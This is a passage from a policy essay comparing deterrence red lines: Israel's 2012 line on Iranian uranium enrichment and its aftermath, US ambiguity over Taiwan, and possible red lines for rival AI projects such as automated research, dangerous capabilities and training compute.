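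Netanyahu announced the 2012 line in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 27. *Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Red Line on Iran*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, sets out the three stages of enrichment he described, which produce uranium containing about 3.5, 20 and 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. According to UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action*, he said "The red line should be drawn right here," placing the line before Iran finished the second stage.

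The second stage matters because most of the enrichment work is done by the time it ends. In natural uranium, each uranium-235 atom comes with about 139 other uranium atoms. At 20 percent enrichment, it comes with only four, and removing most of those produces uranium suitable for a weapon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu* reported that the line on Netanyahu's drawing marked the point where Iran would be 90 percent of the way to having enough weapons-grade material.

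Outside experts translated this into kilograms. BICOM, a British organization that supports Israel, put the threshold at about 225 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, enough to produce the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium needed for one bomb. Israel Hayom (2012) gave a range of 200 to 250 kilograms. It reported that Iran had 91.4 kilograms and was adding about 15 a month. At that rate, Iran would reach 225 kilograms in about nine months. Netanyahu had similarly predicted that Iran would finish the second stage by the following spring or summer.

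Anyone could follow Iran's progress in the regular reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, so it was unusually easy to check whether Iran had crossed the line. But Netanyahu did not say how Israel would respond if it did.

The United States refused to set a similar ultimatum and said only that it would not accept "a nuclear Iran". Guzansky thinks President Obama probably meant a move to build an actual weapon. Israel lacked the heavy American bombs designed to reach deeply buried sites, so it might have had to attack well before Iran reached the American line.

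### How Iran stayed below the line

Netanyahu had predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear red line, and by mid-2013 he could say that Iran had not crossed the one he drew. Iran had kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent below the threshold by turning some of it into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

The line was probably only part of the reason. BICOM reported that Iran had converted some of its uranium by August 2012, the month before the speech. Iran may have wanted reactor fuel, or may already have been trying to make its stock look less threatening. Guzansky accepts that the conversions could be a sign of caution, but thinks they could equally be a sign that Iran had found a way around the line. He adds that Iran could have made some of the converted uranium usable for military purposes again within a few weeks.

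Meanwhile, Iran was increasing its capacity to enrich. It had roughly 11,000 centrifuges installed in the summer of 2012 and about 19,000 by the end of 2013, including around a thousand of a more efficient type. A simple formula shows why this matters. If W is the enrichment work still needed for a bomb, n is the number of centrifuges and r is the work that each does in a month, then the time needed is:

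T = W / (n × r)

Netanyahu's line limited Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which affects the enrichment work remaining (W), but it didn't limit the number of centrifuges (n) or the output of each (r). If all the centrifuges were running and equally efficient, increasing their number from 11,000 to 19,000 would reduce the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb (T) by about 42 percent. Iran could therefore have come closer to a bomb while its stock stayed the same.

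In Altman's terms, Israel's line on Iran was fairly precise and easy to verify, but incomplete, partly because it did not cover plutonium or missiles. A more detailed line might have closed some of these gaps, but each new limit would have needed its own inspections and given both sides something else to argue about.

Diplomats took on that task. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran stopped making 20 percent uranium and began getting rid of its stock. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment level, uranium stock and number of centrifuges together, and gave inspectors more access. The limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so they came much closer than Netanyahu's line to restricting T itself. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions, which Netanyahu had not offered in his speech.

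### From 20 percent to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year and resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. That April, there was an explosion at its Natanz plant. Iran blamed Israel and, rather than slow down, started enriching to 60 percent.

Iran then passed the point that Netanyahu had warned about in 2012. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. Iran had slightly more than that by the spring of 2022, but Israel did not openly bomb its enrichment plants for another three years. By June 13, 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

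Netanyahu had called the threshold urgent in 2012, but Israel did not openly attack when Iran crossed it. This delay weakens the case that the line was a binding commitment. Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, who replaced Netanyahu as prime minister in 2021 and 2022, might not have felt bound by his speech. Israel may also have lacked the means to destroy the underground plants, or American support for trying.

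### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and nuclear scientists on June 13, 2025. Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps toward turning it into weapons. American intelligence had publicly assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The United States joined the attack on June 22, bombing Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

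On June 12, immediately before the attack, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations to inspectors. The two months Trump had given Iran to reach a new nuclear agreement also ran out that day. He had threatened to bomb Iran if it refused a deal, so his ultimatum was the closest thing to a declared red line, though it was meant to compel Iran rather than deter it.

Neither event fully explains the timing. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for an attack the previous November and had originally planned it for April. Israel had by then badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on its border, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Further talks between the United States and Iran were due on June 15, which may have led Iran to think it had a few more days.

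Before its 2025 strikes on Iran, Israel had not said what quantity of uranium or level of enrichment would lead it to attack. The strikes therefore fit Guzansky's idea of a flexible red line. That flexibility helped Israel surprise Iran but did much less to deter it. Iran had continued to accumulate uranium after years of warnings that all options were on the table.

Iran might conclude that stopping short of a bomb did not protect it. Defenders of the strikes could reply that a country with enough material for ten bombs might complete the remaining steps too quickly for anyone to stop it. Both arguments point to the same weakness in a red line drawn at the finished weapon. A state that fears it will detect a crossing too late has a reason to attack before one happens.

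### What inspectors can no longer measure

The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants but left it unclear what had happened to its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In July, *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites.

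His inspectors could not confirm this. As of June 2026, they had not been able to visit the facilities hit a year earlier, and the agency had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Al Bawaba's *IAEA board demands Iran disclose uranium stockpiles* (2026) reported that the agency's board told Iran that month to disclose its stock. In September, Grossi said that inspectors had had almost no access to Iran's nuclear sites for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

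The figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's enriched uranium stock dates from the day of the first Israeli attack. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) notes that Iran has also raised the possibility of enriching to 90 percent. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that Iran let inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

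A line like Netanyahu's would now be almost impossible to enforce, because a government that threatened to attack at a particular quantity could not tell whether Iran had reached it. In 2012, newspaper readers could compare Iran's stock of enriched uranium with the threshold to within a few kilograms. The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich, but they also contributed to the loss of the measurements a precise red line needs.

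### Two kinds of silence

Israel's silence about its own weapons mainly hides a capability, which limits its use as a model for other vague threats. Israel's neighbors could understand that trying to destroy the country might bring a nuclear response without knowing how many bombs it had or exactly what would trigger their use. They could avoid that danger by not attempting an act that was easy to recognize and, for Egypt in 1973, beyond its means anyway.

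A country developing a dangerous technology has no obvious stopping point like a border. Israel seems to have recognized this, since it stayed silent about its own bomb but repeatedly tried to say how far Iran could go.

With AI, too, a state could keep secret how it would sabotage a rival's project and still deter the rival, as long as the rival believed the state could do it. Israel's neighbors believed it had the bomb because of leaks, foreign intelligence and the visible reactor at Dimona. But if the state kept secret what would trigger the sabotage, the rival would have to guess which AI development to avoid, and Israel's experience with its own bomb offers little evidence that the rival would guess correctly.

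## Has ambiguity over Taiwan kept the peace?

Unlike Israel, which conceals a capability, the United States conceals what it intends to do about Taiwan. Its ships and aircraft in the western Pacific are in plain view, but it will not say whether it would use them if China attacked the island. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. China has not invaded since the current American policy began in 1979, and supporters of strategic ambiguity give the policy some of the credit.

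### What Washington says and leaves unsaid

A treaty committed the United States to Taiwan's defense from 1955 until the end of 1979. President Jimmy Carter ended it as part of recognizing the government in Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in its place. Under the act, any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, is "of grave concern to the United States". The act also provides for sales of defensive weapons to Taiwan and makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. But it does not require the United States to use that capacity. If a threat arises, the president and Congress are to decide on "appropriate action".

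The trigger is therefore fairly clear, at least for an invasion, but the United States' willingness to fight is not. When Defense Priorities surveyed 51 experts in early 2025, they disagreed widely about how the United States would respond to a Chinese attack. Defense Priorities took this as a sign that ambiguity was working, though China's leaders may be more certain than the experts.

The policy is meant to deter both Beijing and Taipei. Beijing has to consider that the United States might fight, while Taipei can't be sure of American help, especially if Taiwan had provoked the attack by declaring formal independence. Richard Bush, a former American official who worked on Taiwan policy, calls this dual deterrence. Washington also assures Beijing that it does not support Taiwan's independence, and Taipei that any settlement must be peaceful and have the consent of Taiwan's people.

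### What Beijing says

China set out its own red line in Article 8 of its 2005 Anti-Secession Law. Under it, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means" if supporters of independence bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if "major incidents" that would entail secession occur, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted".

This is nearly the reverse of American policy, because China commits itself to act but is vague about what would make it do so. The law does not define a major incident. The third condition does not depend on anything Taiwan does, since Beijing could decide that its patience had run out after an election, or because too many years had passed. That weakens the law as a deterrent, because Taiwan cannot be sure that restraint will keep it safe. The law is also vague about the response, as "non-peaceful means" could cover anything from a blockade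 to an invasion.

Taiwan's leaders can still tell that a formal declaration of independence would almost certainly cross the line, and none of them has made one. Chinese threats and American pressure may have contributed to this restraint, but so may Taiwan's voters. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* found that only 16 percent of Taiwanese wanted to move toward independence if it risked war with China.

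Even a declaration of independence might not bring an invasion, if Chinese public opinion has any influence. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, surveyed 1,428 people in the summer of 2025 and another 2,506 that winter. In the results published by The Carter Center, 32 percent supported a full-scale attack in response to a declaration of independence, while 81 percent supported limited operations against Taiwan's offshore islands. Respondents in China may not answer such questions freely, though the official position would presumably push them toward supporting an attack.

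### The argument over clarity

In September 2020, Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Foreign Affairs* that ambiguity was no longer enough to deter China. (Sacks is not the Trump adviser of the same name.) They thought China's military had grown so much that doubt about American intentions could tempt Beijing to attack. They proposed that the president say openly that the United States would respond to an armed attack on Taiwan, while repeating that it did not support independence.

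*The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, a 2026 Brookings policy brief, argues that Washington lost little by being vague when the two governments made their bargain, because the Taiwan Strait was then an "insurmountable moat" for China's forces. China now has the world's largest navy. To be deterred, its leaders must believe both that the United States can defeat an attack and that it would accept the losses involved, and ambiguity is meant to leave the second in doubt. The brief adds that a president who declares a commitment has to explain it to voters and can organize allies around it before a crisis. President Obama did not prepare in this way before drawing his red line on Syria.

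Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China, replied to Haass and Sacks that a promise to defend Taiwan that the United States could not yet keep might prompt China to attack. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* suggests that a promise might also lead Taiwan to spend less on its own defense and Beijing to conclude that peaceful unification was no longer possible. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* warns, as Guzansky does, that a clear line lets the rival choose when the crisis comes.

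Some critics think even an ambiguous commitment to Taiwan is too strong. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* starts from the same change in the military balance as the brief for clarity but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that keeping the option of defending Taiwan open required little of the United States in 1979, when American forces dominated the strait, but has since become demanding and risky. The two sides disagree less about how deterrence works than about whether Taiwan is worth a war with China, and they also disagree about how likely that war is. Brookings' *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, which summarizes the series containing both briefs, notes that the authors who saw a greater risk of conflict recommended larger changes in policy.

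Washington can also restrain Taipei by telling it plainly what the United States will not support. In April 2001, President George W. Bush said he would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, later began planning referendums that Beijing saw as steps toward independence. Supporters of ambiguity can blame Bush's statement for Chen's boldness, although Chen's party had favored independence long before it. In December 2003, with China's premier beside him, Bush publicly opposed any unilateral change to the status quo and criticized Chen.

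### Biden's four promises

President Biden came close to adopting clarity without ever making it official policy.

| Date | What Biden said | What officials said next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Listed Taiwan alongside NATO members, Japan and South Korea as places the United States would defend | Policy had not changed |
| October 2021 | "Yes, we have a commitment" to defend Taiwan | Policy had not changed |
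| May 2022 | Yes, he was willing to get involved militarily | Policy had not changed; Biden said so himself the next day |
| September 2022 | Yes, US forces would defend Taiwan against "an unprecedented attack" | Policy had not changed |

The result was "written ambiguity and verbal clarity", according to an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute. Glaser and Zack Cooper called it strategic confusion. China's foreign ministry protested, and after the fourth statement said it reserved the right to take all necessary measures.

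People in Taiwan seem to have paid more attention to the president than to the corrections. *The Risks of Ambiguity*, published by the Network for Strategic Analysis, describes a survey in which 62 percent said a president's public commitment made American help more likely. In *Strategic Clarity and Taiwanese Citizens’ Confidence in the US Security Commitment*, Cheng and Wang (2024) used repeated surveys of the same people, and their results support critics' fear that Biden's promises would make Taiwanese more confident of American protection. Taiwan's government still did not declare independence.

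Beijing may have learned little from the promises. *China Already Expects U.S. Forces to Defend Taiwan*, a 2022 news story, reports on a survey in which ChinaPower, a project of a Washington think tank, questioned 64 policy analysts and former American officials. If the headline is right, Beijing already thought the United States would probably respond, so a formal promise could not have added much. The case for clarity is stronger if Beijing has started to doubt that the United States would fight.

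### Trump and Xi

President Trump has given Beijing more reason for doubt. In 2025 he mostly refused to say whether American forces would defend Taiwan. When asked that November, he said "You'll find out if it happens" and added that Xi understood the answer. He also said Xi had assured him that China would not invade while Trump was president.

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan badly. Trump said that when Xi asked him about Taiwan, he replied "I don't talk about it", according to 2paragraphs' *Trump Says He Dodged Xi's China-Taiwan Question* (2026). That answer was consistent with strategic ambiguity, but his comments afterward were less so. He questioned whether American forces should "travel 9,500 miles to fight a war", said he did not want anyone to "go independent", and described a pending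 $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan as leverage with Xi. Ryan Hass of Brookings (not Richard Haass, who argued for clarity) warned that these remarks would encourage Beijing to press for more. His *Trump's dangerous Taiwan gamble* (2026) adds that Taiwan's leaders will have less reason to listen to Washington if they think it might trade them away. In that case, ambiguity would no longer restrain either Beijing or Taiwan.

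American diplomats have insisted that US policy on Taiwan has not changed. In June, Michael DeSombre said Trump still supported the Six Assurances, which the Reagan administration gave Taiwan in 1982, but he gave no date for the arms sale (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). One of those assurances was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales, which is hard to reconcile with using a sale as leverage. In September, the US ambassador to China also said that Trump had not changed the policy (The Jerusalem Post, *Taipei official*). Trump and Xi had just met in Washington, where they barely discussed Taiwan (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn’t ‘talk much’ about Taiwan*).

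They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence" in relations, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). That is the established American wording, which stops short of opposing independence. AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) noted that the Chinese account did not mention arms sales. The $14 billion arms package was still waiting for Trump's approval.

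The official US wording on Taiwan has stayed the same through three presidential meetings in a year. But it leaves out whether the United States is willing to fight, so Beijing has to judge that from the president's other remarks, which now suggest reluctance. Jacques deLisle calls the combined effect of the meetings an "unstrategic ambiguity" in *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026), though he advises against reading major changes into passing events.

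### What the experiments found

Researchers cannot test a promise that no government has formally made, but they can ask people how they would react to one. For *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*, Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021) ran two survey experiments on random samples of Taiwan's population. In November 2019, they asked respondents to imagine that China had attacked. They varied whether Taiwan had declared independence first, and whether the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to Taiwan's defense. Respondents were most willing to fight when American help was certain, and less willing if Taiwan had declared independence before the attack.

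The second experiment, a year later, measured support for independence if China used force. When American help changed from uncertain to certain, the share likely to support independence rose from about 39 to 47 percent. Clarity might therefore strengthen deterrence by making Taiwan harder to conquer, but weaken it by making Beijing more afraid of losing the island for good. The article does not give sample sizes, so the precision of the eight-point difference is unclear. Opinion after an attack has begun is also weak evidence that a promise of American help would lead Taiwan to provoke one.

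In their own experiment in Taiwan, reported in *The Impacts of US Foreign Policy on Taiwanese Public Support for Independence*, Son and Lee (2024) found that abandoning ambiguity significantly changed support for independence only if China used coercion short of force. If China attacked directly, few respondents supported formal independence, whatever Washington's position. The two studies therefore disagree about what clarity would do in a war, but Son and Lee's result matters more for the period before one, because Taiwan now faces coercion short of force.

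Johnston and colleagues conclude that the United States would deter China best by credibly committing itself both to defend Taiwan and to prevent its formal independence. A promise that applies only if the other side starts the fighting is also the most common kind in Benson's count of alliances. Such a promise also fits American opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Testing survey questions about a hypothetical military conflict between China and Taiwan*, 49 percent of Americans wanted to support Taiwan if China invaded and 44 percent wanted to stay neutral, but neutrality was slightly more popular than support if Taiwan had declared independence first. But Beijing and Washington might not agree on what counts as a declaration of independence.

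Evidence about China is less direct. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, showed excerpts from real news reports to 4,008 Chinese respondents in June 2022 and 3,193 a year later. In both experiments, reading about Russia's invasion raised the share who supported using force against Taiwan by about eight percentage points. Among respondents who also read about Western military aid to Ukraine, support was not distinguishable from that of a comparison group who read about a festival.

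The second experiment distinguished invading Taiwan from limited military operations to force it to accept unification. News of Western aid canceled the increase in support for an invasion, but most of the increase for limited operations remained. This fits the idea that foreign military help deters large attacks better than small ones. But the respondents read about weapons for Ukraine, not a promise to send troops to Taiwan, and the decision would be Xi's.

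### Why a long peace proves little

China has not invaded Taiwan in the 47 years since the United States adopted its current policy of ambiguity, but this is weak evidence that the policy deterred an attack. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of an attack would have been 1 percent a year without the policy, and that the policy either halved it or did nothing. The chance of 47 peaceful years would be 79 percent if the policy worked and 62 percent if it did not. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that the policy worked at only about 56 percent.

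For much of that time, China could not have invaded successfully. It also had reasons to wait, including trade with the West and the hope that Taiwan would eventually agree to unify. Benson, who thinks ambiguity can promote peace, accepts that the peace between China and Taiwan may have had nothing to do with the American commitment. Johnston and colleagues note that outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing how leaders in Beijing and Taipei made their decisions.

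Even if the United States did deter China, ambiguity may not be the reason. If China's leaders expected American forces to intervene all along, a threat they found fairly clear deterred them from invading. In 1996, while China was testing missiles near Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, which gave Beijing better evidence of American resolve than any official document had.

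The 1950s offer a rough comparison between clear and vague commitments. The 1954 treaty explicitly covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but was vague about the smaller offshore islands. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called this approach "deterrence by uncertainty". Chinese forces captured one of the smaller islands, Yijiangshan, in January 1955 and heavily shelled another, Quemoy, in 1958, but they never attacked Taiwan. This is only weak evidence that the clear promise deterred better, because the offshore islands were close to the mainland and much easier to attack, which is also why Washington had hesitated to promise to defend them.

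### Pressure below the line

China has not started a war over Taiwan, but its recent behavior has not otherwise been peaceful. Taiwan's defense ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into its air defense identification zone in 2020 and more than 3,000 in 2024. Taiwan monitors aircraft in this zone, which is mostly international airspace. For decades both sides respected an unofficial median line down the strait. China began challenging it much more often after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and Brookings (2026) describes the line as erased. It also reports that Chinese navy and coast guard ships are around Taiwan almost continuously, and that a Chinese military drone entered Taiwan's territorial airspace for the first time in January 2026.

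China also rehearses blockades. It has closed off areas of international sea and airspace for multi-day exercises, which disrupts Taiwan's trade. In late December 2025, its forces practiced sealing off Taiwan's main ports. Messingschlager thinks this kind of probing is now the main way a crisis could escalate (*Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, 2026).

A real blockade might begin quietly. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) imagines dozens of Chinese coast guard ships starting "routine customs inspections" of merchant vessels bound for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act mentions embargoes, but Beijing could deny that the inspections amounted to an embargo, and an American president would have to decide whether to risk a war over them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 47 percent of Americans would support using the navy to break a blockade, up ten points from 2024.

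None of these steps has led the United States to use force, and it is hard to say which of them should have. Beijing has moved toward the unclear threshold in small steps, much as Western governments did when they armed Ukraine, rather than staying well away from it as supporters of vague thresholds would hope. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that blurred red lines encourage this kind of testing. CNAS's *Beijing Sees One Theater. Washington Should, Too* (2026) similarly calls for clearer commitments, on the grounds that Beijing is checking whether Washington will act or merely issue statements.

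A clear promise to resist an invasion would not stop lesser forms of Chinese coercion. The Brookings brief in favor of clarity concedes that successful deterrence would probably push China further toward indirect coercion. ChinaTalk predicts much the same result from ambiguity and counts it as an advantage, since harassment is easier to manage than war. Chinese pressure grew both while Biden was promising to defend Taiwan and while Trump was declining to, so its growth is poor evidence for either policy. To deter such pressure, Washington would need separate red lines for acts such as stopping merchant ships, each with a response small enough to be believable. The median line in the Taiwan Strait had no such response attached, and China gradually stopped respecting it.

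MIRI cites Taiwan as a familiar example of salami tactics and expects the same problem with AI. Chinese flights and patrols wear Taiwan down, but according to the Brookings brief, such pressure is unlikely ever to give China control of the island. Washington can therefore tolerate much of it and still deter the invasion that would. The problem is worse with AI because a developer that automates its research a little at a time may never need to do anything as conspicuous as an invasion.

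## Which AI developments could a red line name?

A government that wanted to keep a rival from building superintelligence would need a red line whose crossing is about as easy to recognize as an invasion of Taiwan, which would be unmistakable within hours. The main candidates are AI research that runs without people, specific dangerous abilities, very large training runs, large concentrations of chips or the means to make them, and datacenters built to be hard to find or destroy.

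MIRI sets three conditions for a usable red line: the rival cannot reach the feared outcome without crossing it, the threatening state can monitor it, and the threatening state can communicate it clearly. A line that fails these conditions is incomplete, unverifiable or imprecise, which are three of the four defects Altman found in red lines. The fourth, arbitrariness, is not on MIRI's list but affects any line set at a number. The threatening state also needs enough time to act after the rival crosses the line.

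### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks has mostly favored a line at intelligence recursion. In a post that MIRI quotes, he described the trigger as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call a recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance. They add that it could end with nobody in control of the AI, so even the allies of a state that tried it would have reason to worry.

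This line would cover little harmless work. Companies could still use AI as a research assistant, and the line would not affect the many uses of AI outside research.

A red line at automated AI research would be much harder to monitor, because a datacenter where AI systems choose the next experiment looks the same from a satellite as one where people do. The threatening state would need spies, hackers or inspectors inside the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors, but MIRI calls this circular. The threat works only if the state can tell when the rival crosses the line, and it can't tell until the rival has let the inspectors in. The state could instead threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but MIRI admits that this is a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist.

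A rival could also stop just short of full autonomy. Suppose that a piece of research takes people 100 days, and that AI can do a share a of it in almost no time. People still need 100 × (1 − a) days for the rest, so the research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − a)

A rival might get most of what it wanted without crossing a red line drawn at fully autonomous AI research. Automating half the work doubles the speed of research. Automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, the speedup Hendrycks and colleagues used to show how dangerous a recursion could be. Automating 95 percent makes it twenty times as fast, and a company could still truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. Real gains would be smaller because researchers also wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, but full automation would not remove that wait either.

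### Would anyone notice full automation?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies are gradually automating their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

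OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, but they could officially keep these roles long after their decisions had become a formality.

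These are the companies' own accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies.

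Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. A foreign intelligence service would probably see less. It might still steal records showing who was directing the research, which would be more useful for this purpose than an estimate of how fast the research was going. But it would have to decide whether the people named were really in charge.

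Anthropic's written early warning threshold for automated research did not settle the matter either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had also passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Almost four months after mid-July, reviewers with unusual access could say only that a crossing was plausible. That uncertainty is tolerable in a company's safety policy, but a government would need a firmer answer before it attacked.

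Someone relying on public models might have missed the acceleration, because, as Mowshowitz notes, the public record alone is consistent with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had kept for internal use.

Automation is also uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports quick gains in the abilities that AI research requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original data, the length of the tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every four months. Yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If judgment is the last part of research that people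 hand over, full automation may arrive when managers stop overruling the AI's choices, which need not involve any change visible from outside.

### How long would a recursion take?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They attribute an estimate of days to weeks to a critic, David Abecassis. MIRI reports that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, but gives no figure. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same concern and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days.

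Nobody has observed a recursion, so these are all forecasts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), would be surprised by a sudden leap because progress so far has been fairly steady. Delaney also thinks a rival may not notice a takeoff in time if it is too fast, while one that is too slow may never give one country a decisive lead, so others have less reason to attack. A red line at recursion is therefore most useful for speeds in between.

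How much time is enough depends partly on how quickly a government can prove what happened. The Obama administration took nine days to publish its case on the Ghouta attack and about two months to confirm its assessment of the smaller attacks. If a recursion made research ten times as fast, nine days would bring the progress of three months at the old pace, and two months would bring the progress of 20. A two-year recursion would leave time for either investigation. A three-week recursion would leave 12 days after the nine-day investigation to decide on an attack, carry it out and repeat it if it failed.

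The twofold speedup at Anthropic fits a gradual start, but it is little evidence of what would happen once people no longer slowed the work down. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The speedup was already larger than some specialists had predicted. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

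Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections set up under MAIM could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This brings them closer to MIRI's position, but they still have to explain how a state would get the inspections.

### Named dangerous capabilities

A government could name what a rival's AI must not be able to do. "Superintelligence Strategy" lists several "critical capabilities", and MIRI quotes three of them: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A line at fully autonomous research would come slightly earlier than one at recursion, because a rival would cross it by building a system that could do research alone, even if it had not yet put thousands of copies to work.

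A red line that uses terms like "highly sophisticated" or "expert-level" is easy to announce, but people could disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Outsiders can test a model only if the company releases it, and a company whose model could do the company's own research would have good reason to keep it private. A rival could therefore avoid detection by delaying the release.

It could also cross the line without meaning to. MIRI points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software flaws. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, through further tuning and software that lets it act as an agent. A developer might test a model, find it safely below the line and then push it over with an update.

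Many of these abilities have good uses. Software companies want AI that finds flaws so they can fix them, and vaccine researchers need expert knowledge of viruses. MIRI adds that abilities tend to arrive together, so a company trying to build the best model for programming will probably also make it better at AI research.

A developer could reach superintelligence without building a model skilled in virology or cyberattack. It could leave biology out of a model's training, for example, and still automate its own AI research. A red line at expert-level virology might help prevent an engineered pandemic, but it would do little to stop a bid for dominance. The time left to respond after a crossing would also depend on which capability the line named. A rival could use a new cyberweapon on the day it discovered it had one, while a system able to do research without human help might still be years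 from superintelligence.

### The size of a training run

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, which is roughly:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

A red line set at an amount of training compute is easy to communicate because a government can state it as a number in a warning. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that might pose systemic risks.

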